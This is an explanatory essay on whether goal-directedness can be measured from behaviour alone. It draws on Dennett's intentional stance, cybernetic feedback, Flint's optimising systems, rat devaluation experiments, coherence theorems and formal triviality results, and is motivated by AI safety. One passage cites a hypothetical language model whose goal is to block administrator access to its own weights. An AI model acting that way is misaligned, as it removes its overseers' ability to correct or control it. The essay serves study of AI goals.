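# Can goal-directedness be measured from behaviour, without attributing inner states?

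## What would it mean to measure goal-directedness from behaviour alone?

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha recounts how biologists and philosophers argued in the mid-twentieth century over how to understand the apparent goal-directedness of living things, and how students of animal behaviour have argued over which animals are capable of it. AI safety researchers later took up the term through a series of posts by Rohin Shah. In one of them, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah presents the worry about advanced AI as a worry about long-term goal-directed behaviour, but says it is unclear which behaviour counts. An agent that searches through its possible actions and picks the one that scores best on some measure of "goodness" seems to count, but that description also fits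 an agent that searches for actions beginning with the letter "A". Many humans also pursue goals without anyone having built a goal into them.

A mouse runs to a piece of cheese, a thermostat brings a room to twenty degrees, a stone falls to the ground, and a language model agent (a language model with tools and a task to carry out over many steps) edits a program until its tests pass. All four lead to a predictable end state. Most people would say that the mouse pursues the cheese and that the stone does not pursue the ground, and would hesitate over the thermostat and the agent. The stone is the most reliable of the four, so the difference cannot be how reliably something reaches an end state. A measure of goal-directedness would need a different criterion, preferably one that allows for degrees of goal-directedness.

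One way to look for the difference is to examine the system's internal workings. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) call this the mechanistic approach and contrast it with the behavioural approach, which relies on what the system does.

### What "without inner states" can mean

An inner state is anything inside a system that, according to a theory, causes its behaviour, such as a belief, a desire or a stored representation of a goal. A measure of goal-directedness can do without inner states in at least three ways, which are easy to confuse.

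In the most modest sense, measuring goal-directedness from behaviour alone means gathering evidence without looking inside the subject. The measurer watches the mouse, moves the cheese, blocks a passage and watches again, but does not examine the brain. She can still draw conclusions about the brain afterwards, just as a doctor who diagnoses an infection from a fever and a rash makes a claim about the inside of the patient without having seen the virus.

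A stronger demand is that the definition of "goal-directed" assume nothing about what is inside a system. Any two systems that would behave alike in every circumstance must then get the same score, even if one plans its moves and the other looks them up in an enormous table. An engineer may still read a program's source code to find out what it would do in untested situations, provided that the score depends only on that behaviour.

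The strictest demand rules out the words "wants", "believes" and "expects". It comes closest to behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to do without mental terms.

The main measures meet these three demands to different degrees. An experimenter can satisfy all three by pushing a system off course and recording whether it comes back, since pushing and coming back are just movements. In a devaluation test, an animal psychologist spoils a food and checks whether the animal still works for it. The evidence is behavioural, but psychologists commonly infer from it that the animal stores a representation of the outcome, and that inference is not neutral about what is inside the animal. Comparisons of goal-based with mechanical descriptions can stay neutral. So can maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which scores how much better a candidate goal predicts behaviour than random choice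 does. It is less clear whether these two avoid mental vocabulary. Both describe goals by assigning numbers to outcomes, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which introduced MEG, counts such utilities among the mental states that an observer ascribes. Counterfactual adaptation tests whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. It has a purely causal formulation, but *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses "knew" and "expects", in quotation marks, to explain it.

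### The intentional stance

Much of this work starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Taking the physical stance means predicting from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics, as a chemist does with an exotic material or a cook does with a pot left on the burner. Taking the design stance means ignoring the material details and assuming that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction no longer holds if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium.

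The intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to desire. The predictor then expects the system to do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true. Dennett's working rule is to assume the system believes all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. Attributing false beliefs or bizarre desires requires a special explanation. The strategy works on people nearly all the time, and on other mammals well enough to help people design traps. It has some success with clams, chess computers and thermostats. An electrician once used it to explain to Dennett how to protect a water pump from lightning, saying that lightning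 always wants the best way to ground but sometimes settles for second best.

Some objects fail the test that lightning passes. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room, which could be described as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. A rational lectern with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. But the description doesn't help the audience predict anything new, because everyone already knew the lectern would not move and Dennett chose the belief and desire to fit. The falling stone fails for the same reason, since anyone who knows that things fall learns nothing more by attributing to it a desire for the ground.

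This makes the test seem to depend on how much the observer knows. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, and who therefore need no talk of beliefs. Humans would then seem to be believers only for observers of limited intelligence. Dennett answered that the Martians could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, but would not see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

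From this Dennett drew his most disputed claim, that being reliably predictable in this way is "all there is to being a true believer". His evidence for beliefs is behavioural, but he describes them in mental terms and meant those descriptions seriously. He could do both because, on his account, to believe something is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. He did not take the belief to be a separate object behind the behaviour.

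Dennett did think that a system's internal organisation was relevant. A simple thermostat has so few links to the world that the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If it were given eyes that recognise shivering people, some geography and the ability to buy fuel, its internal organisation would have to become more complex, until it suited hardly any job other than heating rooms. So when the intentional stance works on a versatile system, that is some evidence about the system's insides. But someone first has to find that the stance works, and only then tries to interpret some of the internal states as representations. Dennett separated two empirical claims. The first is that human behaviour shows a pattern which the language of belief and desire captures, and he thought this beyond doubt. The second is that a matching pattern of sentence-like states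 in the brain produces the pattern in behaviour. He expected some loose version of the second claim to prove true, but thought that it could turn out false without undermining the first.

### When is a pattern real?

Ten years later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to say what makes such a pattern more than a projection. He printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots, using one program that alternates ten black dots with ten white ones to make a row of thick black bars. He then added a different amount of random noise to each frame. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. A frame with little noise can be sent in fewer bits by describing the alternating dots and listing the exceptions. The list grows with the noise, and in the noisiest frame this method saves nothing. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is more efficient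 than the dot-by-dot listing, whether or not anybody has thought of that description.

He then applied the criterion to agents, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. One could in principle build a working computer out of these cells, and hence a chess player, which would take perhaps ten trillion of them. An observer could predict what it does by applying the rule to every cell for several hundred thousand rounds. An observer who guessed that it was playing chess could look for white's best move instead. That prediction is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine, but it takes far less work. Every cell is in plain view, yet someone who looked only at individual cells would not see that the machine was playing chess.

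Dennett's position, which he called a mild realism, is awkward for measurement because a behavioural measure built on it may have to report two goals that predict behaviour equally well. In one example, two observers, Brown and Jones, interpret a woman called Ella in different ways. Both predict her well over the years and write off their misses as noise, but on an important occasion Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. Dennett held that even after the event there may be no deeper fact about which of them had her real beliefs, since the loser's record elsewhere may be just as good. The philosopher Jerry Fodor disagreed. He thought beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour corresponds to structures in the brain, so inspecting the brain could in principle settle the matter.

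Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical. They argue that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, because a score only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. Dennett could have agreed that a score indicates fit but rejected the conclusion, since how well a given model fits is an objective matter. They do have a point about the choice of model, which Dennett also left partly to the observer's interests. A score can be objective once the candidate goals and the kinds of outcome are fixed, but it can still depend heavily on who chose them.

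### Shimi and Ngo on defining the term

The AI safety researcher Adam Shimi argued for a behavioural definition in an online exchange with Richard Ngo, another researcher in the field. People want to know whether less goal-directed systems would be safer, and whether they could compete with more goal-directed ones. Safety and competitiveness depend on what a system does, so two systems that behave identically in all environments are equally safe and equally competitive. A concept meant to predict those properties should therefore not distinguish between them. Shimi accepted that in practice, examining a system's internal structure may be the only way to find out how it would behave. The structure would then be used to compute goal-directedness, but not to define it.

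Ngo replied with an analogy to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps to predict whether they are safe to be around, yet two equally angry people can differ in how dangerous they are, perhaps because one is tired and goes to bed. So a useful predictor need not depend on the same things as the outcome it predicts. A purely behavioural definition of anger would also work poorly, since people can fake anger, or feel it and do nothing. Ngo argued more broadly that people are much better at reasoning about intentional systems than at sorting behaviour into abstract classes. He also doubted that anyone could build two generally intelligent systems with the same behaviour in every situation but different cognition, short of using an infinite lookup table, and he saw little use in shaping a concept around that case.

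His best example was AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The full system searches through many possible continuations of a game, but its value network, which judges positions, still plays very well without search. Someone observing only the moves would struggle to tell whether the program was searching, but knowing whether it searches helps predict how it will play in positions nobody has seen yet.

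Shimi conceded that the argument from prediction probably failed as stated, but still held that identical behaviour should mean identical goal-directedness. The later post *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* restates his position and distinguishes it from behaviourism, because Dennett does ascribe beliefs and desires, based on behaviour and circumstances. According to the post, the project could fail if nobody can formalise the range of behaviours that goal-directed systems show.

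Ngo's objections are strong against avoiding mental vocabulary and against relying on observed behaviour when better evidence is available. They are weaker against staying neutral about a system's internals. AlphaGo's search matters because it changes what the program would do in new positions, so the example even gives Shimi some support. Shimi's sense of "behaviour" covers what the program would do in all of those positions, of which an observer only ever sees a sample.

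### How strongly, towards what, and how well

A measure of goal-directedness is meant to capture how strongly a system pursues a goal. A mouse that heads for the cheese eight times out of ten seems to pursue it less strongly than one that does so every time. Which goal the mouse is pursuing is a separate question. If the cheese has always been on the right, a mouse that runs right may be after the cheese or may just favour that side. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods for inferring from behaviour which goal a system is optimising, addresses this question. MacDermott and colleagues instead ask to what extent the system is optimising a goal at all.

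Capability is harder to separate out. A mouse with a poor sense of smell may miss the cheese as often as one that hardly cares. Rajcic and Søgaard give the extreme case of a stone that craves cheese. It cannot move, so whatever it does is the best it can do, and a careless comparison with optimal behaviour would give it the highest score. They describe a remedy from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who first estimate what a system can do and then compare its performance with the best those abilities allow.

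### The mouse as a diagram

An example from MacDermott and colleagues introduces the few terms that the formal measures share. A mouse stands in the middle of a short track, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be to the left or to the right. The mouse perceives where the cheese is and moves left or right. The cheese's position is S, the mouse's move is D, and whether the mouse gets the cheese is T.

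A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The mouse's policy, written P(D | S), gives the probabilities of going left and right when the cheese is on the left and when it is on the right. It fully describes the mouse's behaviour in this small world without mentioning its brain.

Now draw arrows from S to D, because the position of the cheese affects the move, and from both S and D to T, because whether the mouse gets the cheese depends on where the cheese is and where the mouse goes. The result is a causal Bayesian network: a graph of variables whose arrows show direct causes, together with the probability of each variable given its causes. Multiplied together, these give the probability of any complete course of events:

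P(S, D, T) = P(S) · P(D | S) · P(T | S, D)

The network also shows what happens under an intervention, which means setting a variable, or changing how it depends on others, from outside the system. Suppose the mouse always goes to the cheese. An observer who sees it go left can infer that the cheese is on the left. If an experimenter puts the mouse on the left, that inference fails, because the position of the cheese did not affect the move. In the formula, the experimenter has removed the factor P(D | S) and fixed the value of D, leaving the other factors unchanged. She could also change a dependence, for example by rigging the floor so that a step to the left carries the mouse to the right.

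To add a candidate goal to the diagram, the analyst defines a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such as plus one if the mouse gets the cheese and minus one if it does not. Marking D as a decision and adding a utility variable that depends on T turns the network into a causal influence diagram (CID). A CID does not specify the rule for the decision, so the mouse could follow any policy. The analyst can then compare the policy the mouse actually follows with the policies that would serve the candidate goal.

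Longer tasks need a series of such choices. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the system starts in a state, acts, and moves to a new state that depends only on the current state and the action. On a longer track, the state would be the positions of the mouse and the cheese, and the mouse would choose again at every square. Rajcic and Søgaard apply the same scheme to software, replacing the mouse with a language model and the track with a server. Instead of getting cheese, the goal is to block administrator access to the model's own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

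The labels "decision" and "utility" are hypotheses, so drawing the diagram does not show that the mouse has a goal. An analyst could draw the same kind of diagram for the stone, labelling its resting place a decision and attaching a utility to the ground. MEG tests the labels by how well they predict the policy, and counterfactual adaptation tests them by whether the policy changes when an experimenter alters the floor and the mouse can find out.

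## How did cybernetics, biology and animal psychology test for goals?

Scientists tested for goals by interfering with systems long before anyone drew causal diagrams of them. In the 1940s, the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, examined whether a system corrects its course. From about 1980, animal psychologists made a reward less appealing or broke the link between the reward and the animal's actions.

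### Behaviour corrected by its own errors

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. They left out the thing's internal structure so that one classification could cover animals and machines. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft device that had to predict where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived.

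Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches some definite relation to another object. They admitted that this definition was vague, and made it more precise with negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. For example, when a target veers away from a target-seeking torpedo, the signals reaching the torpedo change, and it turns to reduce the error. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense, even though someone designed the clock for a purpose, because its movement leads to no particular final state.

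A light-seeking machine whose feedback overcorrects will swing further each time and miss its target. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to the mouth. A miss can therefore be evidence of a goal if the errors centre on the goal.

The natural test is to move the target or push the torpedo and look for a correction, but this doesn't work for everything. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to adjust to new information about the frog during the strike, yet Rosenblueth and colleagues still counted the strike as purposeful. To test it, an experimenter would have to vary the frog's position beforehand and see whether the direction of the strike varied with it.

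### Persistence and plasticity

Philosophers and biologists turned this idea into two behavioural signs. A system shows persistence if it returns to its course after a disturbance, and plasticity if it can reach the same end from many starting points and by many routes. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite wrote about plasticity in 1947, and Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* still builds on his concept. In 1950 Gerd Sommerhoff looked for a general account to cover people, organisms incapable of intentions, and machines. The philosopher Ernest Nagel approved of that aim and made persistence and plasticity the core of his own account.

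One of Nagel's examples was the water content of mammals' blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. When an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water and its muscles change how fast they release it. The level returns to normal after a rise or a fall, unless the disturbance is too large or something breaks down.

Neither sign requires a mind. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) holds that goal-directedness requires no intention, and it applies both signs to cases such as a beetle that steers by polarised light. The signs work less well for people. Okasha points out that people take up goals and drop them, and that after a failure they may try another means, switch goals or give up. A tester who obstructed someone once might record low persistence when the person had changed their mind.

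The signs can also fit several possible goals. When two possible goals normally go together, a useful test disturbs one without the other. The philosopher Larry Wright discussed freshwater plankton that rise and sink over the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant and, he thought, their oxygen supply too. Experiments with artificial lamps can separate the two, because lamps change the light without changing the oxygen. Okasha thinks Wright had some of the biology wrong, and that the plankton probably benefit by avoiding predators, but the method is sound.

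### Flint's optimising systems

The AI safety researcher Alex Flint gave a more general version in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He defined an optimising system as one that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, despite disturbances on the way. The definition applies to whole physical systems, such as a building site together with its workers, who will replace a wall if someone removes it overnight. A satellite doesn't qualify, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge.

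Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with the guess x = 1 and repeatedly adjusts x to reduce (x² − 2)², using the rule

new x = x − step size · 4x(x² − 2)

If someone overwrites x with 3 while the program is running, later steps bring it back towards 1.414. The basin is smaller than the one Flint describes, which includes every number the computer can represent. If x is overwritten with −3, the program settles on −1.414, which makes the expression just as small, and if x is overwritten with 0, the program stops there. Even in a system this simple, a tester has to try a range of disturbances to find where the basin ends.

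### The ball in the bowl

A ball placed anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, and rolls back if someone flicks it. It shows both persistence and plasticity, yet hardly anyone thinks it has a goal.

The 1943 classification excludes the ball for a different reason. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted behaviour as purposeful only if the thing supplies its own energy, and a ball gets its energy from whoever lifted or flicked it. But they also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the energy comes from outside the bird, so a gull soaring home to its nest would not count as purposeful.

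Following Sommerhoff, Nagel added the condition that the variables governing the system must be independent of one another. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau found counterexamples to several readings of this condition. If any two independent variables will do, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band counts as goal-directed, because its swing depends on both gravity and air temperature, which changes the band's length. If there must be two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath still counts. If those forces must also be coordinated, the condition wrongly excludes the kidneys and muscles, because each responds only to the water in the blood.

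In Nagel's last version, the match between disturbance and correction has to depend on how the system is put together, not just on the laws of nature. His example was the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Once someone unhooks it from the engine, any speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Bedau answered that a ball in a bowl also meets this condition, because the ball no longer returns if someone smashes the bowl. Adding complexity doesn't help either, since Bedau describes a pendulum that still has no goal even though its length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

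Bedau concluded that the ball is not goal-directed because its rolling benefits nobody. If an animal had a ball and bowl inside it as an organ of balance, the same rolling would be part of a goal-directed system, because it would be good for the animal. This proposal classifies the standard examples well, but a behavioural measure cannot use it, because two balls could roll identically when only one was part of a goal-directed system. Pursuits that benefit nobody, such as a moth's flight into a flame, are also a problem for the proposal, though Bedau could reply that the moth's way of steering normally benefits the moth.

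Flint accepts the ball as an optimising system, but a weak one. It still reaches the bottom if its position or speed changes, but not if there is a barrier across the slope or someone replaces it with a cube. With a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the combined system can overcome the barrier too. Nagel had worried that if the ball counts, nearly everything counts and the term becomes useless. A graded score mostly avoids that problem, just as temperature is a useful measure even though everything has one.

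Grading remains difficult. Flint measures robustness by the number of dimensions along which a system can be disturbed and the size of the disturbances it absorbs, but there is no neutral list of dimensions. A ball in a deep valley can absorb enormous pushes, while a mouse may abandon its cheese after a loud noise. Flint also proposes retargetability, which separates the ball in the valley from the robot more clearly. A tiny change to the robot's memory can make it deliver its ball somewhere else just as reliably, and no equally small change to the ball and valley would have the same effect. However, the tester has to change the robot internally to apply this criterion.

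### The bottle cap

Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that some definitions of optimisation absurdly count a bottle cap as an optimiser. The cap keeps the water in the bottle, and only a tiny share of the water's possible arrangements have all of it inside. *Defining optimization* concludes more generally that a very small change can greatly reduce the states open to a system without adding an optimiser.

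Flint's definition excludes the cap. The water starts and stays inside, so the basin of attraction is no larger than the target. The cap looked like an optimiser only because nobody had disturbed the water. If someone takes out a drop, it does not go back.

Other containers do meet Flint's definition of an optimising system, though. Lobsters can walk into a lobster pot but seldom find their way out, so over time those nearby end up inside, and one that a diver releases may well end up inside again. The pot, the lobsters and the seabed together therefore count as an optimising system. Flint could accept this, having argued that one often cannot say which part of such a system does the optimising. But we cannot tell from the definition whether the pot has a goal or only the lobsters do.

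### Food that is not there

According to the feedback account, signals from the goal guide purposeful behaviour. The philosopher Israel Scheffler argued against this with cases such as an animal searching for food that isn't there, since missing food sends no signals. Okasha gives the example of a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. The salmon never reaches its end state, so a test that only records where systems end up would fail to identify its goal.

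One way to handle the salmon case is to ask what the salmon would do if the stream still had water. It would presumably get there from many starting points and around many obstacles. Nagel's criteria allow for this because they concern what a system can reach. An experimenter can often check by restoring the missing object. This works for the salmon, but less well when it is unclear what to restore. An animal rummaging through leaves might stop for a beetle, a seed or a mate, and a different statement about what it would do is true for each. Okasha thinks that hypothetical behaviour may help, but that it is better to appeal directly to something internal, such as a representation of the goal that the system compares with its actual state.

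Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, look at how behaviour starts and stops as well as how it responds to disturbance. An animal pursuing a goal may succeed, keep trying, or give up in a coherent way. In their main example, a well-known error, an infant who has several times found a toy at place A will often reach for A again, even after watching someone hide the toy at B. Barandiaran and Rama count this reaching as goal-directed even though the toy is not there. A searching animal, unlike a wandering one, usually stops when it finds what it is looking for, so their criterion gives a tester more to observe in an unsuccessful search.

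### Spoiling the reward

An insect's flight towards a light counts as goal-directed if the test is persistence and plasticity, but researchers in animal cognition usually reserve the term for action that stems from something like beliefs and desires. A route that looks planned is not enough to show that an action has such a source. The hunting spider *Portia* makes long detours around obstacles, losing sight of its prey on the way, but Okasha cites experiments showing that it follows a simple rule based on the horizontal lines it can see.

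The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two stricter criteria: the action must depend on whether the animal currently wants the outcome, and on whether the action brings the outcome about. In a review of operant learning, Blaisdell (2008) treats the two corresponding laboratory tests as ways of telling goal-directed behaviour from habit. Suppose a rat presses a lever for food pellets. What it gains by pressing is roughly

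gain = [P(pellet | press) − P(pellet | no press)] × value of a pellet

Outcome devaluation lowers the value of the pellet without changing how much pressing raises the chance of getting one. Contingency degradation makes the pellet equally likely whether or not the rat presses, while its value stays the same. If the rat presses because of what it gains by pressing, either change should make it press less. If pressing is a habit, meaning a response that past rewards have attached to the lever and its surroundings, the rat should keep pressing for a while after either change.

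*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first devaluation experiment of this kind, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. One group then ate pellets and fell ill from an injection of lithium chloride. The other group had the pellets and the illness at separate times. After several rounds, the first group was eating fewer pellets than the second. The experimenters then gave all the rats access to the lever, but delivered no pellets. The first group pressed the lever less than the second.

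The test had to take place without pellets. Otherwise, the rats could have learned during it that pressing now produced something unpleasant, and even a habit would have weakened. Instead, the rats had to rely on two things they had learned at different times: that pressing produced pellets, and that the pellets were no longer good.

A dispute followed over whether rats must retaste a food that has been paired with illness before the test. Balleine and Dickinson paired sucrose with illness just once, and found that only rats that later retasted the sucrose pressed less. They concluded that a rat has to learn by direct experience that it now dislikes the sucrose. Robert Rescorla then found that rats cut back even without retasting. His rats pressed a lever for one reward and pulled a chain for another, and they cut back on whichever action had earned the reward he paired with illness.

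Balleine and colleagues suspected that it depended on how close the action was to the reward. They trained sixteen thirsty rats on a two-step routine, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. The rats first worked for water, and then for a 20 per cent sucrose solution in a single half-hour session. Eight rats had the injection immediately afterwards, and eight had it six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. During the sucrose session, both groups performed each step between 5.5 and 6.9 times a minute on average. The next day, with no reward available, the immediate group performed the second step less often than the delayed group (F(1, 14) = 11.9), but the groups did not differ on the first step. In a follow-up experiment, every rat had the immediate injection, and half then tasted the sucrose again. Retasting made rats perform the first step less often but had no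 effect on the second.

The same rat can fail the devaluation test on the first step of a routine and pass it on the second. The rat cut back on the first step once it had tasted the sucrose again, so its earlier failure did not show that it was indifferent to the outcome. Passing on the second step may not show much foresight. Balleine and colleagues attribute it to a Pavlovian process in which whatever is closely tied to the reward becomes unpleasant when the reward does.

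### Making the action useless

In contingency degradation, the reward stays attractive but the animal no longer needs to act to get it. Suppose a pellet arrives in 5 per cent of the seconds in which a rat presses a lever and in none of the others. The experimenter then adds free pellets, so that one also arrives in 5 per cent of the seconds without a press. Pressing is followed by a pellet as often as before, but it no longer makes a pellet more likely. A rat that is sensitive to the effect of its action should press less, while a rat that responds only to the pairing of lever and pellet has no reason to.

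But the rat might also slow down because free pellets fill it up and give it a reason to wait by the food tray. To control for this, an experimenter can train two actions with different rewards and give away only one of the rewards. If the rat mainly cuts back on the action trained with that reward, fullness and distraction are poor explanations. In another version, the experimenter moves the reward from one action to another and checks whether the animal learns the change. Dickinson argues that rats meet both of his criteria.

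In the mouse diagram, devaluation changes the utility of the outcome, and degradation removes the arrow from the action to the outcome. Mechanised causal graphs formalise such manipulations.

### When an action becomes a habit

After long training, rats may go on working for a food even after it has been devalued. Dickinson called this behavioural autonomy, and in 1985 he attributed it to the steady rate at which well-trained rats press, rather than to the amount of training itself. A rat that presses at a steady rate no longer experiences that pressing more brings more food and pressing less brings less. In support of this, he found that even briefly trained rats tended to develop habits when their rate of pressing only weakly affected their rate of reward, as when a pellet becomes available only every so often and pressing faster earns hardly anything extra. The same activity can therefore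 be either an action or a habit, depending on how the animal was trained.

A devaluation score therefore describes one activity at one stage of training, not the animal as a whole. It can also disagree with the disturbance test. If someone moved a rat with a lever-pressing habit to the far side of its cage, the rat would probably walk back and start pressing again. It would show persistence and plasticity in reaching the lever, even though its pressing no longer depended on wanting the pellets. Moving the rat can show that its behaviour is directed at reaching the lever, but only changing the pellets' value can show whether it is also directed at getting them.

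### What does passing the tests show?

Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson argued in 1990 that we should explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action results from a belief about its outcome, combined rationally with a desire for that outcome. Contingency degradation is the test for the belief, and outcome devaluation is the test for the desire.

Okasha reports that Colin Allen, Marc Bekoff and Peter Carruthers think Heyes and Dickinson's standard is too high, because it requires the animal to know about cause and effect. An animal might want food, believe the food is behind a rock and go there, without being able to work out what would happen if it did something else. Okasha agrees. He would instead attribute beliefs and desires when behaviour is so flexible and complex that no other explanation is feasible, though he concedes that this standard is vaguer.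 Heyes and Dickinson defended their standard by arguing that a mental map or a search image can guide an animal without working as a belief does, and that only experiments on instrumental action, where the animal's own behaviour produces the reward, can reveal the difference.

Other critics think that passing such a test shows only that the animal responds to certain changes in certain ways. The lever might remind the rat of sucrose, the sucrose might remind it of being ill, and the resulting aversion might slow it down without any reasoning. The ethologist David McFarland denied that even human behaviour is genuinely goal-directed. Okasha doubts that experiments can settle the matter, because a perfect behavioural imitation of beliefs and desires would, by definition, produce the same behaviour as real ones.

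The devaluation test rules out the most minimal reading, on which only the rat's present surroundings matter. The rat gets no sign during the test session that the sucrose has become unpleasant, and in Adams and Dickinson's experiment the illness was paired with eating the pellets, not with pressing the lever. Whatever slows the rat down must therefore have stayed inside it since the earlier sessions. Rescorla's result shows that it must also be specific to one reward, since his rats cut back on the action that had earned the devalued reward. This is good evidence that the rat stores a trace of the outcome. To show that the trace is a belief, an experimenter would need to find that it combines with many other things the rat has learned, and a box with one lever and one chain provides few opportunities for that.

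## Can any behaviour be described as the pursuit of some goal?

A machine in the box with the lever and the chain might pull the chain at every opportunity, even when the pellets are spoiled or given away. By the animal psychologists' tests, it isn't working for pellets, but perhaps its goal is to pull the chain. A utility function that assigns 1 to pulling the chain and 0 to pressing the lever makes the machine a perfect maximiser, since no other behaviour would score higher. If the machine alternated between the two, a utility function that rewards alternation would also make it a perfect maximiser.

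The recipe works for any system. Let h be a history, meaning everything that has happened so far, and let a be an action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Whatever the system does is optimal under this utility function. (If the system sometimes chooses at random, the function assigns a 1 to every action it might take.) So if "goal-directed" means "optimal for some utility function", then the mouse, the thermostat and the stone all qualify. This is the triviality problem, and Dennett's lectern, with its desire to stay where it is, was an informal version of it. Dennett's complaint about the lectern also applies here, because an analyst has to know everything the system would do before she can write the function.

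### What coherence theorems leave open

The formula comes from Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, a reply to a common argument about advanced AI. That argument starts from theorems showing that anyone who departs from expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. Suppose someone will pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa, and another to swap cocoa for tea. After three swaps they have the tea they started with and three pennies fewer. A very capable AI would presumably avoid such losses, so it would maximise the expected value of some utility function. The argument concludes that it would pursue goals in the way that makes advanced AI worrying.

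Shah objected to the last step because maximising some utility function is compatible with any behaviour, so it cannot imply goal-directedness unless all behaviour is goal-directed. The research group AI Impacts makes the same point about whole histories in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* Whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that history above every other. For example, the person with the tea may enjoy going round in circles and consider three pennies a fair price for it.

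To rule this out, the analyst has to assume something about what the person cares about. Suppose that only the drink in their hand and the number of pennies in their purse, n, matter to them. The three swaps then require

U(tea, n) < U(coffee, n − 1) < U(cocoa, n − 2) < U(tea, n − 3)

so tea with three fewer pennies would have to be better than tea with all of them. If we also assume that the person prefers more money to less, no utility function fits. The theorem now excludes some behaviour, but only because of the two assumptions.

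Katja Grace of AI Impacts thought Shah had conceded too little. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she defined goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argued that coherence arguments do favour it. Her claim is compatible with Shah's, because there could be pressure on incoherent systems to change in a particular direction even though coherence itself excludes no behaviour. Shah's point matters more for measurement, because it means that finding a utility function that fits a system is no evidence that the system has a goal.

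### A formal version of the problem

If the trick depends on rewarding actions directly, a more careful definition might avoid it. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) tests this with a definition in which the system tries to bring about an event in its surroundings. The paper assumes that the observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, over any number of trials.

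They represent the system as a transducer. At each step, a transducer produces an output with certain probabilities, takes an input, and becomes another transducer. A transducer has no internal state, so a planning program and a lookup table that always behave alike are the same transducer, as Shimi would want.

The observer's interpretation takes the form of a teleo-environment, a second transducer that receives the system's actions and returns what the system senses. At each step it also produces a signal, either "success" or "nothing", which the system doesn't receive. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of achieving success at least once. The teleo-environment represents both the world the system supposedly believes it is in and the goal it supposedly has. It need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

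Every system is optimal for some teleo-environment. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a companion paper, proves this and describes a "doom" environment where success never happens. Every policy there has a success probability of zero, so all policies are optimal. An observer can therefore interpret any system as doing its best in a hopeless situation.

If we disallow ties, a system counts as goal-directed only if it is the single best policy for some teleo-environment. McGregor and colleagues proved that the systems that meet this condition are exactly the deterministic ones, meaning those that always do the same thing after the same history.

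The machine that always pulls the chain illustrates why every deterministic system meets it. Suppose an environment gives success with probability 3/4 at each step, whatever the machine does at that step, but switches to the doom environment as soon as the machine fails to pull. A machine that always pulls has a probability of (1/4)ⁿ of going n steps without success, which shrinks towards zero, so it is certain to succeed eventually. A machine that presses the lever at the first step succeeds with probability only 3/4, because it has no chance of success after that step. Pressing the lever later reduces the probability of success by less, but still reduces it. The same construction works for any deterministic policy, provided the environment sometimes produces every possible input. Otherwise, two policies that differ only in their response to an input that never occurs would tie.

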